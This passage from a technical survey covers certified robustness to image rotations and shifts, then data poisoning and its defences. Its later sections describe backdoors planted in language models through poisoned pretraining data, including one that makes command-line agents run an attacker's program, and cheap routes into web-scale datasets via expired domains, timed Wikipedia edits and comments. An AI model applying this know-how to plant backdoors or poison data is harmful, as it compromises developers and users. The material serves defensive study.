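The road-sign networks also had no certified images when the camera moved by up to a metre, while the other networks had between 21% and 83% of images certified. Replacing the black border with a reflection of the image didn't help. Durand and colleagues conclude that the road-sign networks are brittle. That fits the networks' poor record against pixel changes, but a certified share of zero doesn't prove it, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases and the bounds also include images that no camera movement could produce. A failure on one of those images is enough to block a certificate.

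The width of the intervals probably matters too. A roll is an ordinary rotation, and Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST images for rotations six times as large, though it used a different network and worked in one-degree intervals. With six-degree intervals, it certified 86%. Durand and colleagues covered the whole range at once, and the share of MNIST images they certified for yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

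They also tested a network that helps a pilot determine whether the runway is visible. It had no robustness training, and they could certify only 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree.

### Controllers that act on camera images

Unlike a classifier's answer, a controller's action changes what the camera sees next. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) certifies which states such a system can reach. One of its test systems is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms.

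1. Start with a range of possible states, such as a first arm between 45 and 50 degrees.
2. Treat each arm as a separate picture with its own transformation. The first arm rotates. The second rotates and also shifts with the end of the first.
3. Use DeepG to bound the pixels of each arm and of its mask, which marks where the arm covers the background.
4. Combine them. A pixel's value is α × arm + (1 − α) × background, where α is the mask's value, so the verifier has to bound products as well as sums.
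5. Carry the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion, which gives a box that contains every possible next state. Repeat from that box.

The method produced useful boxes for several time steps on Acrobot and two other simulated systems, with colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Bounding one Acrobot image of that size took 26 seconds. The boxes grow at every step because each is computed from the last, including its excess width, and the second arm's angle is affected most. The method also needs exact equations of motion and a scene that can be separated into distinct objects. Estornell and colleagues therefore consider it suited to simulation and say that a real robot would need further guarantees.

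### Noise on the angle

In randomized smoothing for geometric attacks, the system can transform the input by a random κ with standard deviation σ, instead of adding noise to its pixels, and then take the usual vote. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, show that this is simple when transformations compose, meaning that

Tβ(Tγ(x)) = Tβ+γ(x).

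If the attacker applies γ and the system then applies a random β, the result is the original image transformed by β + γ. The attack only moves the centre of the noise, so the Gaussian radius still applies, measured in units of κ. With σ = 30 degrees, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius would be 38 degrees. The noise has one dimension however many pixels the image has, so the √d problem does not arise.

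Rotations of a pixel image don't compose exactly, because two turns of 15 degrees interpolate twice and blur the image more than one turn of 30 degrees. The attacked image therefore isn't quite one of the images assumed in the argument.

Fischer and colleagues fix this by nesting one vote inside another. After each random rotation, an inner vote adds pixel noise, which keeps its answer unchanged under any ℓ2 change smaller than some E. If the interpolation error is always below E, the inner vote gives the same answer for two successive rotations as for the equivalent single rotation, so the argument holds again. If the error exceeds E with probability at most ρ, subtracting ρ from pA and adding it to pB keeps the radius valid. The two sample counts multiply, so on ImageNet, 50 rotations with 2,500 noisy copies each require 125,000 passes, which take about 100 seconds.

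How the system obtains E determines what it can promise.

- **Heuristic.** It ignores the interpolation error and omits the inner vote. This gives no certificate, but it is a useful defence. When an attacker chose the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 85%, compared with 26% for the undefended network.
- **Distributional.** It estimates an E that holds for nearly all images of a certain kind, or a separate E for each test image. The certified accuracy then predicts how the system will do on similar images. With an E that covers 99% of images, certified accuracy at 30 degrees was 85% on MNIST, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet.
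- **Individual.** It certifies that an image which may already have been rotated gets the same answer as its unseen original.

An individual guarantee is easy for norm balls, because if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′. But turning a rotated image back doesn't recover the original. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute the range of values each pixel of the original could have had, and bound the error over all the originals those ranges allow. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, this method certified 81% of attacked images. They report no such results for larger images.

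The ImageNet figures carry a weaker guarantee than the others. Finding the worst interpolation error over all angles took too long, so the team used the largest error found at ten random angles. The certificate therefore formally covers only an attacker who picks angles at random. These certified figures also differ from those first published because the team later found a programming error.

### TSS

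*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds noise to κ only for transformations that compose in a suitable way, such as brightness and contrast changes, Gaussian blur and whole-pixel shifts. For rotation and scaling, it returns to adding noise to the pixels.

The system rotates the image to a series of closely spaced angles and computes an ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each one. Suppose every certificate is for the same class and has a radius of at least 0.5. If the image at every angle in between is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 from one of these rotated images, the certificates cover the whole range of angles.

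The leftover error is the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest one in the series. Li and colleagues bound it by measuring the distance at many extra angles and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between them. The extra angles take little compute because they don't involve the classifier. On CIFAR-10, 556 angles need a classifier vote, and about 200 more between each neighbouring pair need only a distance measurement. The bound takes under two seconds to compute and works for any network.

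| Rotation | TSS | DeepG | Fischer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 22% |
| ImageNet, up to 30° | 30.4% | – | 16% (random attacks only) |

A certified defence doesn't always make a classifier more robust, though it did on CIFAR-10. Under the adaptive attacks there, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the smoothed classifier kept 69.4% accuracy, compared with 21.4% for an undefended one. On ImageNet the figures were 37.8% and 37.0%, so the main gain was the proof. For scaling by up to 30% on ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy was higher, at 49.8% compared with 36.4%, although a stronger attack might lower it.

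### GSmooth

Li and colleagues need a new mathematical analysis for each transformation, which is difficult for effects such as zoom blur that have no simple formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation instead. It encodes the parameter and the image separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into a picture. The system then adds noise with standard deviation σ1 to the parameter and σ2 to the code. The certified radius is

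R = (1/2M)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), with M = max √(1/σ1² + D²/σ2²).

D measures how far the imitated transformation is from composing neatly. If D is zero, M is 1/σ1 and the formula reduces to the usual radius. Otherwise, the noise in the code must compensate for the difference, and the radius shrinks.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 44.6% of images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, which the earlier methods couldn't handle. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65.6%, five points below TSS.

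The certificate applies first to the imitation. Hao and colleagues prove that it also holds for the real transformation if the imitation's error is always below some ε, with the radius multiplied by 1 − Aε, where A is a constant that depends on the imitating network. The theorem assumes this bound. Proving it for every permitted parameter is a separate verification problem, and measuring the error on sample images would give only an estimate.

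### Choosing between proofs and votes

| Method | Guarantee | Time or passes to certify an image | Most demanding dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | Proof for every κ in the range | Usually under 10 seconds | Tiny ImageNet |
| Durand and colleagues | Proof for every κ in the range | 50 seconds to 94 minutes | GTSRB |
| Fischer and colleagues | 99% confidence, if E holds for the image | 20 seconds to 8 minutes | ImageNet |
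| TSS | 99.9% confidence | For rotations, up to 10,000 passes at each angle | ImageNet |
| GSmooth | Statistical, if the imitation is accurate enough | One vote, plus computing M | CIFAR-100 |

On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG certifies 65% of images and TSS certifies 70.6%. Neither is clearly better, because the Super-DeepG figure comes from 100 images and has a standard error of about five points. Super-DeepG gives a deterministic proof for the ordinary network, which needs one pass to classify an image. TSS uses a smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over up to 10,000 passes for each image. Its certificates also have a small chance of being false, which Yang and colleagues argue may be unacceptable in a self-driving car.

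Smoothing has the advantage on large networks because it only has to run them, whereas a verifier's bounds get looser with every layer. None of the deterministic methods here has certified a full-size ImageNet classifier.

The certificates for rotation, except the individual guarantee of Fischer and colleagues, start from the untransformed image. They can show that the classifier's prediction for a test image would hold under any permitted rotation, but a road-sign system in use receives only the rotated image.

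Both approaches need many more checks as parameters are added. Super-DeepG splits each parameter's range into N pieces, so with N = 250 it checks 250 cells for a rotation and 62,500 for a shift in two directions. A general perspective change has eight parameters and would take about 10^19. The series of angles in TSS would multiply in the same way. Noise on κ needs no such grid, and TSS uses it to certify 32.8% of ImageNet images against a five-parameter combination of blur, brightness, contrast and shifts. This works only because these transformations compose. A rotation combined with a shift doesn't fit the simple formula even before interpolation, because the result depends on which comes first.

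## How data poisoning is defined

A data poisoner changes the data a classifier learns from, and so has to predict how those changes will affect training. Attacks that change pixels or rotate images do not alter the trained classifier.

This makes poisoning a two-level problem. At the outer level, the attacker picks a training set D′ from the permitted set T(D) around the clean data D, to maximize J(M(D′)), the attacker's score for the trained model. At the inner level, the training procedure M finds the classifier f that best fits D′:

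M(D′) = the f that minimizes the sum of L(f(x), y) over all examples (x, y) in D′.

Suppose a learner separates speed limit signs from stop signs by a single number, the share of red in the image, with the boundary halfway between the two class averages. Fifty speed limit signs average 0.3 and fifty stop signs average 0.7, so the boundary is 0.5. An attacker adds ten completely red images labelled "speed limit". The speed limit average rises to 25/60, or 0.417, and the boundary moves to 0.558. The learner now misclassifies every stop sign with a value between 0.5 and 0.558.

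The attacker can solve this example exactly because the learner's answer has a formula, but a neural network has no such formula. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a direct attack as training the network, adjusting the poison and training again, so each adjustment takes a full training run. The result also depends on random choices, such as the starting parameters, that the attacker may not know.

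*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most practical attacks as heuristics for the two-level problem. *MetaPoison* (2020) simulates a few training steps and follows the gradient back through them to the poisoned images. *Witches' Brew* (2020) alters images until their training gradient points the same way as the gradient that would teach the network the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Ordinary training on those images then moves the parameters where the attacker wants them. If one heuristic fails, a better one may still succeed, as with pixel attacks.

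### What the attacker may change

The table gives the main permitted sets, with budgets for the 50,000 road-sign photographs.

| Permitted set | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | Add or remove up to k examples in total | Add 50 photographs |
| Label flips | Change up to k labels but no images | Relabel 50 stop signs as speed limits |
| Small changes to many examples | Change up to k images by at most ε each, but no labels | Alter 5,000 photographs by up to 16/255 |
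| Corrupted fraction | Replace up to a share η of the data with arbitrary examples | Replace 0.1%, or 50 photographs |

The size of the symmetric difference is the number of examples that belong to one training set but not the other. An insertion or a deletion adds one to this count, but a replacement adds two because it is a deletion and an insertion. If D contains a, b and c, and D′ contains a, b and d, the two sets differ in both c and d. A label flip also adds two, because it replaces one labelled example with another. A budget of 50 therefore allows 50 insertions but only 25 replacements or flips. Anyone comparing certificates that state a bound on k has to check which count they use.

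When an attacker can only flip labels, the set of permitted poisoned datasets is finite but huge. With two classes, there are about 10^170 ways to flip 50 of 50,000 labels, so nobody can train a model on every resulting dataset to find the most damaging one.

An attacker who makes small changes to many examples needs wide access to the data, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, considers a very demanding assumption. The survey contrasts this attack with one that changes a few examples freely. Limits on the change to each image can use measures other than an ℓ∞ norm. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) limits the number of changed pixels for an attacker who pastes a small patch onto a photograph.

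### Contamination models

Statisticians have studied corrupted data since the 1960s, usually assuming that a fraction η of the data is corrupted. The standard models of corruption are listed below from weakest to strongest, where P is the distribution of clean data.

- **Huber contamination.** The data come from the mixture (1 − η)P + ηN, where the attacker chooses N. The attacker can only add bad data.
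- **Total variation contamination.** The attacker replaces P with any distribution that changes the probability of every event by at most η. This allows the attacker to remove good data as well as add bad data.
- **Strong contamination.** The attacker sees the whole clean sample of n examples, then replaces up to ηn of them with anything.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses the strong model because it generalizes the others. Suppose 1% of sign photographs show snow and the contamination level η is also 1%. Huber contamination lowers the share of clean snowy photographs only from 1% to 0.99%. Under total variation contamination, the attacker can replace all the snowy photographs, so the learner never sees a sign in snow.

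Seeing the sample gives the attacker more power. Suppose a source produces values that are all equally likely, and a learner wants to know how many different values there are. If there are a million, 5,000 draws will contain about 12 repeated pairs, and the learner can estimate the total from the number of repeats. An attacker who sees the sample and may delete 1% of it can remove every repeat, which makes the source look much larger. An attacker who must choose a strategy before the draw can't target the repeats this way, because they don't know which values will repeat.

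Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a larger sample can cancel this advantage. The learner collects many more examples than it needs and trains on a random part of them, which the attacker can't predict. This works for additions, deletions, replacements and label flips. They conclude that hiding a dataset from the attacker doesn't add much robustness. But the sample size in their theorem grows with the fourth power of the number of examples the learner needs, so secrecy could still matter for a real dataset. A learner that needs 1,000 examples might have to collect around a trillion.

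Strong contamination is also harder to handle than naturally occurring outliers. Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, prove that any deterministic estimator that withstands strong contamination also copes with clean data in which extreme values are common. Some estimators that cope with such data fail under strong contamination, even when they only estimate an average.

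### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theory has similar models for labelled examples. Under malicious noise, each example is selected at random with probability η, and the attacker may replace the selected examples. Under nasty noise, the attacker can corrupt the same number of examples on average, but sees the full dataset and chooses which ones. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) shows that malicious noise is equivalent to Huber contamination, again if the learner can collect more data. Nasty noise is the labelled counterpart of strong contamination.

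*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious and nasty noise. Under mild conditions, the lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise. For η = 10%, that is about 11% and 20%.

Whether efficient algorithms can handle nasty noise as well as malicious noise depends on what the learner knows about the inputs. If an algorithm has to work for every input distribution, any problem that can be learned efficiently with malicious noise at rate η can also be learned efficiently with nasty noise at the same rate, with an extra error of about η. If the distribution is fixed in advance, then for any number r, however large, some problem has an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at a rate η but none that tolerates nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof of this second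 result relies on a standard assumption from cryptography.

Some algorithms ignore contradictory examples, meaning any pair with the same input and opposite labels. For these algorithms, the gap is at most a factor of two, for the same reason that a replacement counts as two changes in symmetric difference. A nasty attacker can replace a clean example in one step. An attacker who can only add data needs two additions to do the same, one to cancel the clean example with an oppositely labelled copy and one to insert the new example.

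### Three goals

The attacker's score J depends on the goal.

- **General damage.** J is the model's average loss on clean test data.
- **One chosen test input.** The attacker picks an input x* and a wrong label y*, and J is −L(f(x*), y*). The model can stay accurate on everything else.
- **Backdoor.** J rewards the attacker's chosen output on inputs with the trigger and normal behaviour on all other inputs.

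To plant a backdoor in a road-sign classifier, an attacker would add training photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits. After training, the attacker would have to put a yellow sticker on a real stop sign to trigger the backdoor. A poisoning attack on one chosen input does not require the attacker to alter that input after training.

The attacker doesn't always have to supply the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in language models that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's own machines, and the backdoor also worked with paths of this kind that were not in the poisoned data.

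### Clean-label attacks

A clean-label attack makes small changes to training images but keeps their correct labels, so people can't detect it by checking the training set for mislabelled images. *Witches' Brew*, which presents one such attack, gives the example of an airport scanner that classifies luggage. An attacker who wants a particular bag to pass as safe slightly alters some training images of safe bags. Human checkers confirm the labels, and the trained system does well on its tests, but it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

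One way to do this is a feature collision. A network converts each image into internal features and draws its decision boundary among them. The attacker alters an image of a safe bag so that its features are close to those of the target bag, even though the two images look different. Training moves the boundary to keep the altered image on the safe side, and the target bag ends up there too.

A feature collision is much harder to arrange if the victim trains a network from scratch, because the features change throughout training. *MetaPoison* was the first clean-label attack to succeed in that setting.

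*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that also need no trigger and don't reduce the model's general performance. These are hard to detect because neither the labels nor the test accuracy looks wrong.

### The 2025 pretraining study

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

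They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Every size had runs with about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on more clean text. The two smallest sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran each setting three times, for 72 models in total.

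The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so a budget of 0.1% would have allowed about 600 times as much text.

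In smaller experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. One experiment trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Another fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

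The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The models tested were also far smaller than today's leading models, so the figure of 250 is unproven for them.

### Later results

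Hu and colleagues tested a more complex backdoor and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into command-line assistants. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant run a program chosen by the attacker. With the file-path trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1%.

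This attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full poisoning rate. Each figure comes from a single training run. The number of poisoned documents required therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour being implanted, even if it doesn't depend much on the amount of clean data. The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage, because every model was trained on the same amount of text.

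Evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain more of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after clean fine-tuning, but a model with 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The poison planted a general preference instead of a triggered behaviour, which may explain why this result conflicts with other evidence.

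### Counting examples or fractions

For a training set of 50,000 images, limiting the attacker to 50 poisoned images is the same as limiting them to 0.1% of the set. If the developers expand the set to 5 million images, the fixed limit still allows 50 poisoned images, but the percentage limit allows 5,000. How the attacker gets data into the set determines which limit is realistic, and the attacker's goal determines which one predicts the damage.

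Developers can dilute the poison with more clean data if the damage depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, dilution doesn't help, and a larger web collection gives the attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

That conclusion may not extend to attacks without a rare trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden preference. They found that poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so success followed the percentage of examples that were poisoned.

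General damage also appears to depend on the poisoned fraction, η. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoned pretraining raises perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly Cη^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A smooth loss would normally give a = 2, because the parameters would move in proportion to η and the loss, being flat at its minimum, would grow with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. They show that this can happen when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data.

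One plausible reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it gives the model few if any examples of a normal response to the trigger. Clean text does, however, contain examples that counteract a general preference or random errors.

Guarantees from robust statistics usually limit the error caused by a corrupted fraction η of the training data. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents could stay within a limit on average error and still have a backdoor, because it behaves normally without the trigger.

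### Getting data into web-scale training sets

An attacker can poison web data without breaking into a developer's systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, one of which uses expired domain names. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images later. If a website's domain name has expired, an attacker can buy it and supply different images. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

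The other method exploits the regular snapshots of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach a page can add false text just beforehand, so the snapshot keeps it.

Developers can detect swapped images by checking cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the original files. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. For snapshots, the team recommends a random order or a delay that gives editors time to undo changes.

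Public comment sections offer attackers a wider route into training data. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. They inserted comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through a standard data-cleaning process. About 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of success. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

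The real number is probably higher for the gibberish backdoor. The test comments averaged 38 words of normal prose, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study were much longer and consisted mostly of random tokens. Some websites also block automated comments. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

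## Robust statistics as a defence against poisoning

Developers who can't keep every poisoned example out of their training data can try to limit the damage. Robust statistics offers ways to do this when an unknown fraction η of the data may be arbitrary. It starts with estimating an average, a much simpler problem than training a classifier.

Suppose 1,000 clean measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an attacker changes one of them to a million, the mean jumps to about 1,000. The median, the middle value in sorted order, typically moves by no more than 0.0025. Even an attacker who can replace 1% of a very large sample can shift the median only from the 50th percentile of the clean data to the 51st, which is 0.025 higher, by moving the lowest 1% of values to the top. Zhao estimates the standard deviation in a similarly robust way, by dividing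 the median distance from the median by 0.674.

Even with unlimited data, no estimator of the mean can guarantee an error below 0.0125 when an attacker controls 1% of the data. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.025 apart overlap so heavily that an attacker can make them identical by mixing 1% of bad data into each. The learner then can't tell which mean is right, so its error is at least 0.0125, half the distance between the means, in one of the two cases.

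The unavoidable error is larger if clean data can contain rare extreme values. Suppose 99% of clean values are 0 and 1% are 10, so the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. An attacker who replaces every 10 with a 0 makes this source look exactly like one that produces only zeros. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, if the learner knows only an upper bound on the clean data's variance, the unavoidable error is of order √η instead of η.

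### Why high dimension is harder

Suppose each clean example has d = 10,000 independent features, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A clean example is typically √d = 100 from the true mean, and nearly all are between 98 and 102 from it. An attacker who controls 1% of the data sets every feature of every outlier to 1. Each outlier is then exactly 100 from the true mean, so neither its distance nor any single feature looks unusual. But together the outliers move the sample mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, while the unavoidable error is still of order 0.01.

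Taking the median of each feature separately doesn't help. Each median is off by about 0.0127, but over 10,000 features these errors combine to a distance of 1.27, slightly more than the error of the ordinary mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order η√d.

The Tukey median avoids this problem. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest number of data points on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. It is close to the middle of the data in every direction, including the diagonal along which the outliers lie, so for Gaussian data its error stays of order η however large d is. But computing it is NP-hard in general. Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane describe another method with the same accuracy, but the number of directions it checks grows exponentially with d. In 2016, Diakonikolas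 and five co-authors found the first efficient method whose error doesn't grow with the dimension.

### The filtering algorithm

An estimator doesn't have to find every outlier. Outliers in random directions mostly cancel out, so they barely move the mean. To move it far, they have to lie in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction.

If a fraction η of the data moves the mean by δ, those points must on average lie δ/η from the true mean along the direction of the shift. They therefore add at least

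η·(δ/η)² = δ²/η

to the variance. In the example, δ is 1 and η is 0.01, so the variance along the diagonal rises from 1 to about 100. Even a shift of 0.1 would double it.

The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, so a computer can find it efficiently, without checking directions one by one. The filtering algorithm uses this direction as follows.

1. Compute the mean of the current data and the direction v in which the data vary most.
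2. If the variance along v is close to what clean data would have, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point is from the mean along v. Find a distance beyond which there are far more points than clean data would contain, and remove all the points beyond it.
4. Go back to step 1.

In the example, the outliers are 99 from the contaminated mean along the diagonal, and clean points are almost never more than 7 from it, so one round of filtering removes all the outliers. A more careful attacker might put them only three standard deviations out. About 0.13% of clean points lie at least that far out on the same side, so the filter would remove one clean point for about every seven outliers. At two standard deviations, the filter would remove more clean points than outliers and do more harm than good, but outliers there move the mean by only 0.02.

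Diakonikolas and Kane prove that filtering works if the clean data are stable, which means that removing any fraction η of them hardly changes their mean or variance in any direction. Formally, let μ be the true mean. For every direction v of length 1, and every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − η of the clean points x, stability requires

|average of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ and |average of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/η.

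The final error is then at most a constant times δ. For Gaussian data, δ is of order η√log(1/η), or about 0.02 for η = 0.01. If the clean data have only bounded variance, δ is of order √η, or about 0.1 for the same η. In that case, a randomized version of the filter removes each extreme point with probability proportional to its squared distance along v.

The stopping rule also acts as a certificate. If the largest variance is at most 1 + λ, the mean of the remaining data is within a constant times δ + √(ηλ) of the true mean. This holds whatever the attacker did, but only if the clean data are stable and their expected variance is known. The Gaussian result also needs a number of examples proportional to d/η², which is 100 million here before any constant factor.

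Later work simplified the method or reduced its memory use without improving its error. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) give each example a weight and adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the largest variance. The algorithm in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reads the data only once and uses memory roughly proportional to d instead of d², but needs about d times as many examples. Under strong contamination, no efficient statistical-query algorithm can achieve error of smaller order than η√log(1/η).

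### Filtering a training set

Data sanitization, the removal of suspicious examples before training, usually relies on simpler rules. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies two such rules for two-class problems. A sphere filter removes examples too far from their class average. A slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages.

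They wanted to know how much damage any attack could do once a filter was in place. Let F be the set of all examples that would pass the filter, and suppose the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a fraction η of the clean ones. For any model with parameters θ, define

U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + η · (largest loss of θ on any example in F).

Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so that total can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's clean loss can't exceed U(θ) either. The algorithm looks for the lowest such limit by repeatedly finding the worst example in F for the current model and adjusting the model. The examples it collects form a real attack, which shows how tight the limit is.

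The certificate from Steinhardt and colleagues is approximate because it assumes that the loss on test data is close to the loss on training data, and that the filter removes no important clean examples. It also needs access to the clean data and a convex loss, which rules out training a whole neural network. They therefore offer it as a way to assess a filter during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

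The table shows the test error of a linear classifier protected by both filters. The image tasks are to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, and the text task is to distinguish positive from negative film reviews.

| Dataset | Poison added | Error without poison | Filters use the true class averages | Filters use the poisoned averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% in tests, 7% certified | 40% |
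| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | At most 4% in tests, 10% certified | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |

In practice, defenders don't know the true class averages, so the filters have to estimate them from poisoned data. An attacker can put most of the poison in one place, which drags a class average towards it and rotates the line that the slab filter uses. The filters then accept points they would otherwise reject. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with 5% poison or less.

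The reviews were vulnerable even when the filters used the true averages. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and many are irrelevant to the task. This lets an attacker do damage with poisoned points that stay at an ordinary distance from the class average.

### Attacks that pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) later designed attacks against five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three remove, respectively, examples that a preliminary model fits badly, examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and examples that don't fit the few directions accounting for most of the data. With 3% poison, the attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% when detecting spam in the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

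The attacks get past the neighbour filter by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each one has near neighbours. For a linear classifier with two classes, the attacker can put all the poison at just two points without weakening the attack. To get past filters based on distance, the attacker looks for the most harmful points that stay within the filters' thresholds.

One attack begins by choosing decoy parameters, which fit the training data well but give many wrong answers on test data. The attacker then looks for poison that leads training to those parameters. The trained model fits this poison well, so a defence that removes examples with a high loss won't catch it.

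Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which is generous to the attacker. Their poisoned emails might also look strange to a human reader. But none of the earlier attacks they tested evaded the filters, so a developer who tried only those attacks would have thought the filters worked.

### Filtering gradients with Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the filtering algorithm to gradients instead of inputs. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples average to roughly zero. If the clean examples alone have an average gradient g, the poisoned ones must have an average of

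−g·(1 − η)/η

to cancel it. With 1% poison, that is 99 times as long as g and points the opposite way. Poison that has pulled the model far from a good solution should therefore show up as high variance among the gradients.

Sever trains a model, computes the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes the examples most extreme in that direction, retrains, and repeats.

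Sever's guarantee requires the clean gradients to have a standard deviation of at most s in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. With at least 90% probability, Sever then finds parameters at which the true average gradient is at most of order s√η, plus any error from imperfect training. This limit doesn't grow with the number of parameters. If the loss is convex, the resulting model is close to the best possible. A neural network's loss is only guaranteed to be nearly flat at that point, and the condition on the clean gradients would be hard to check.

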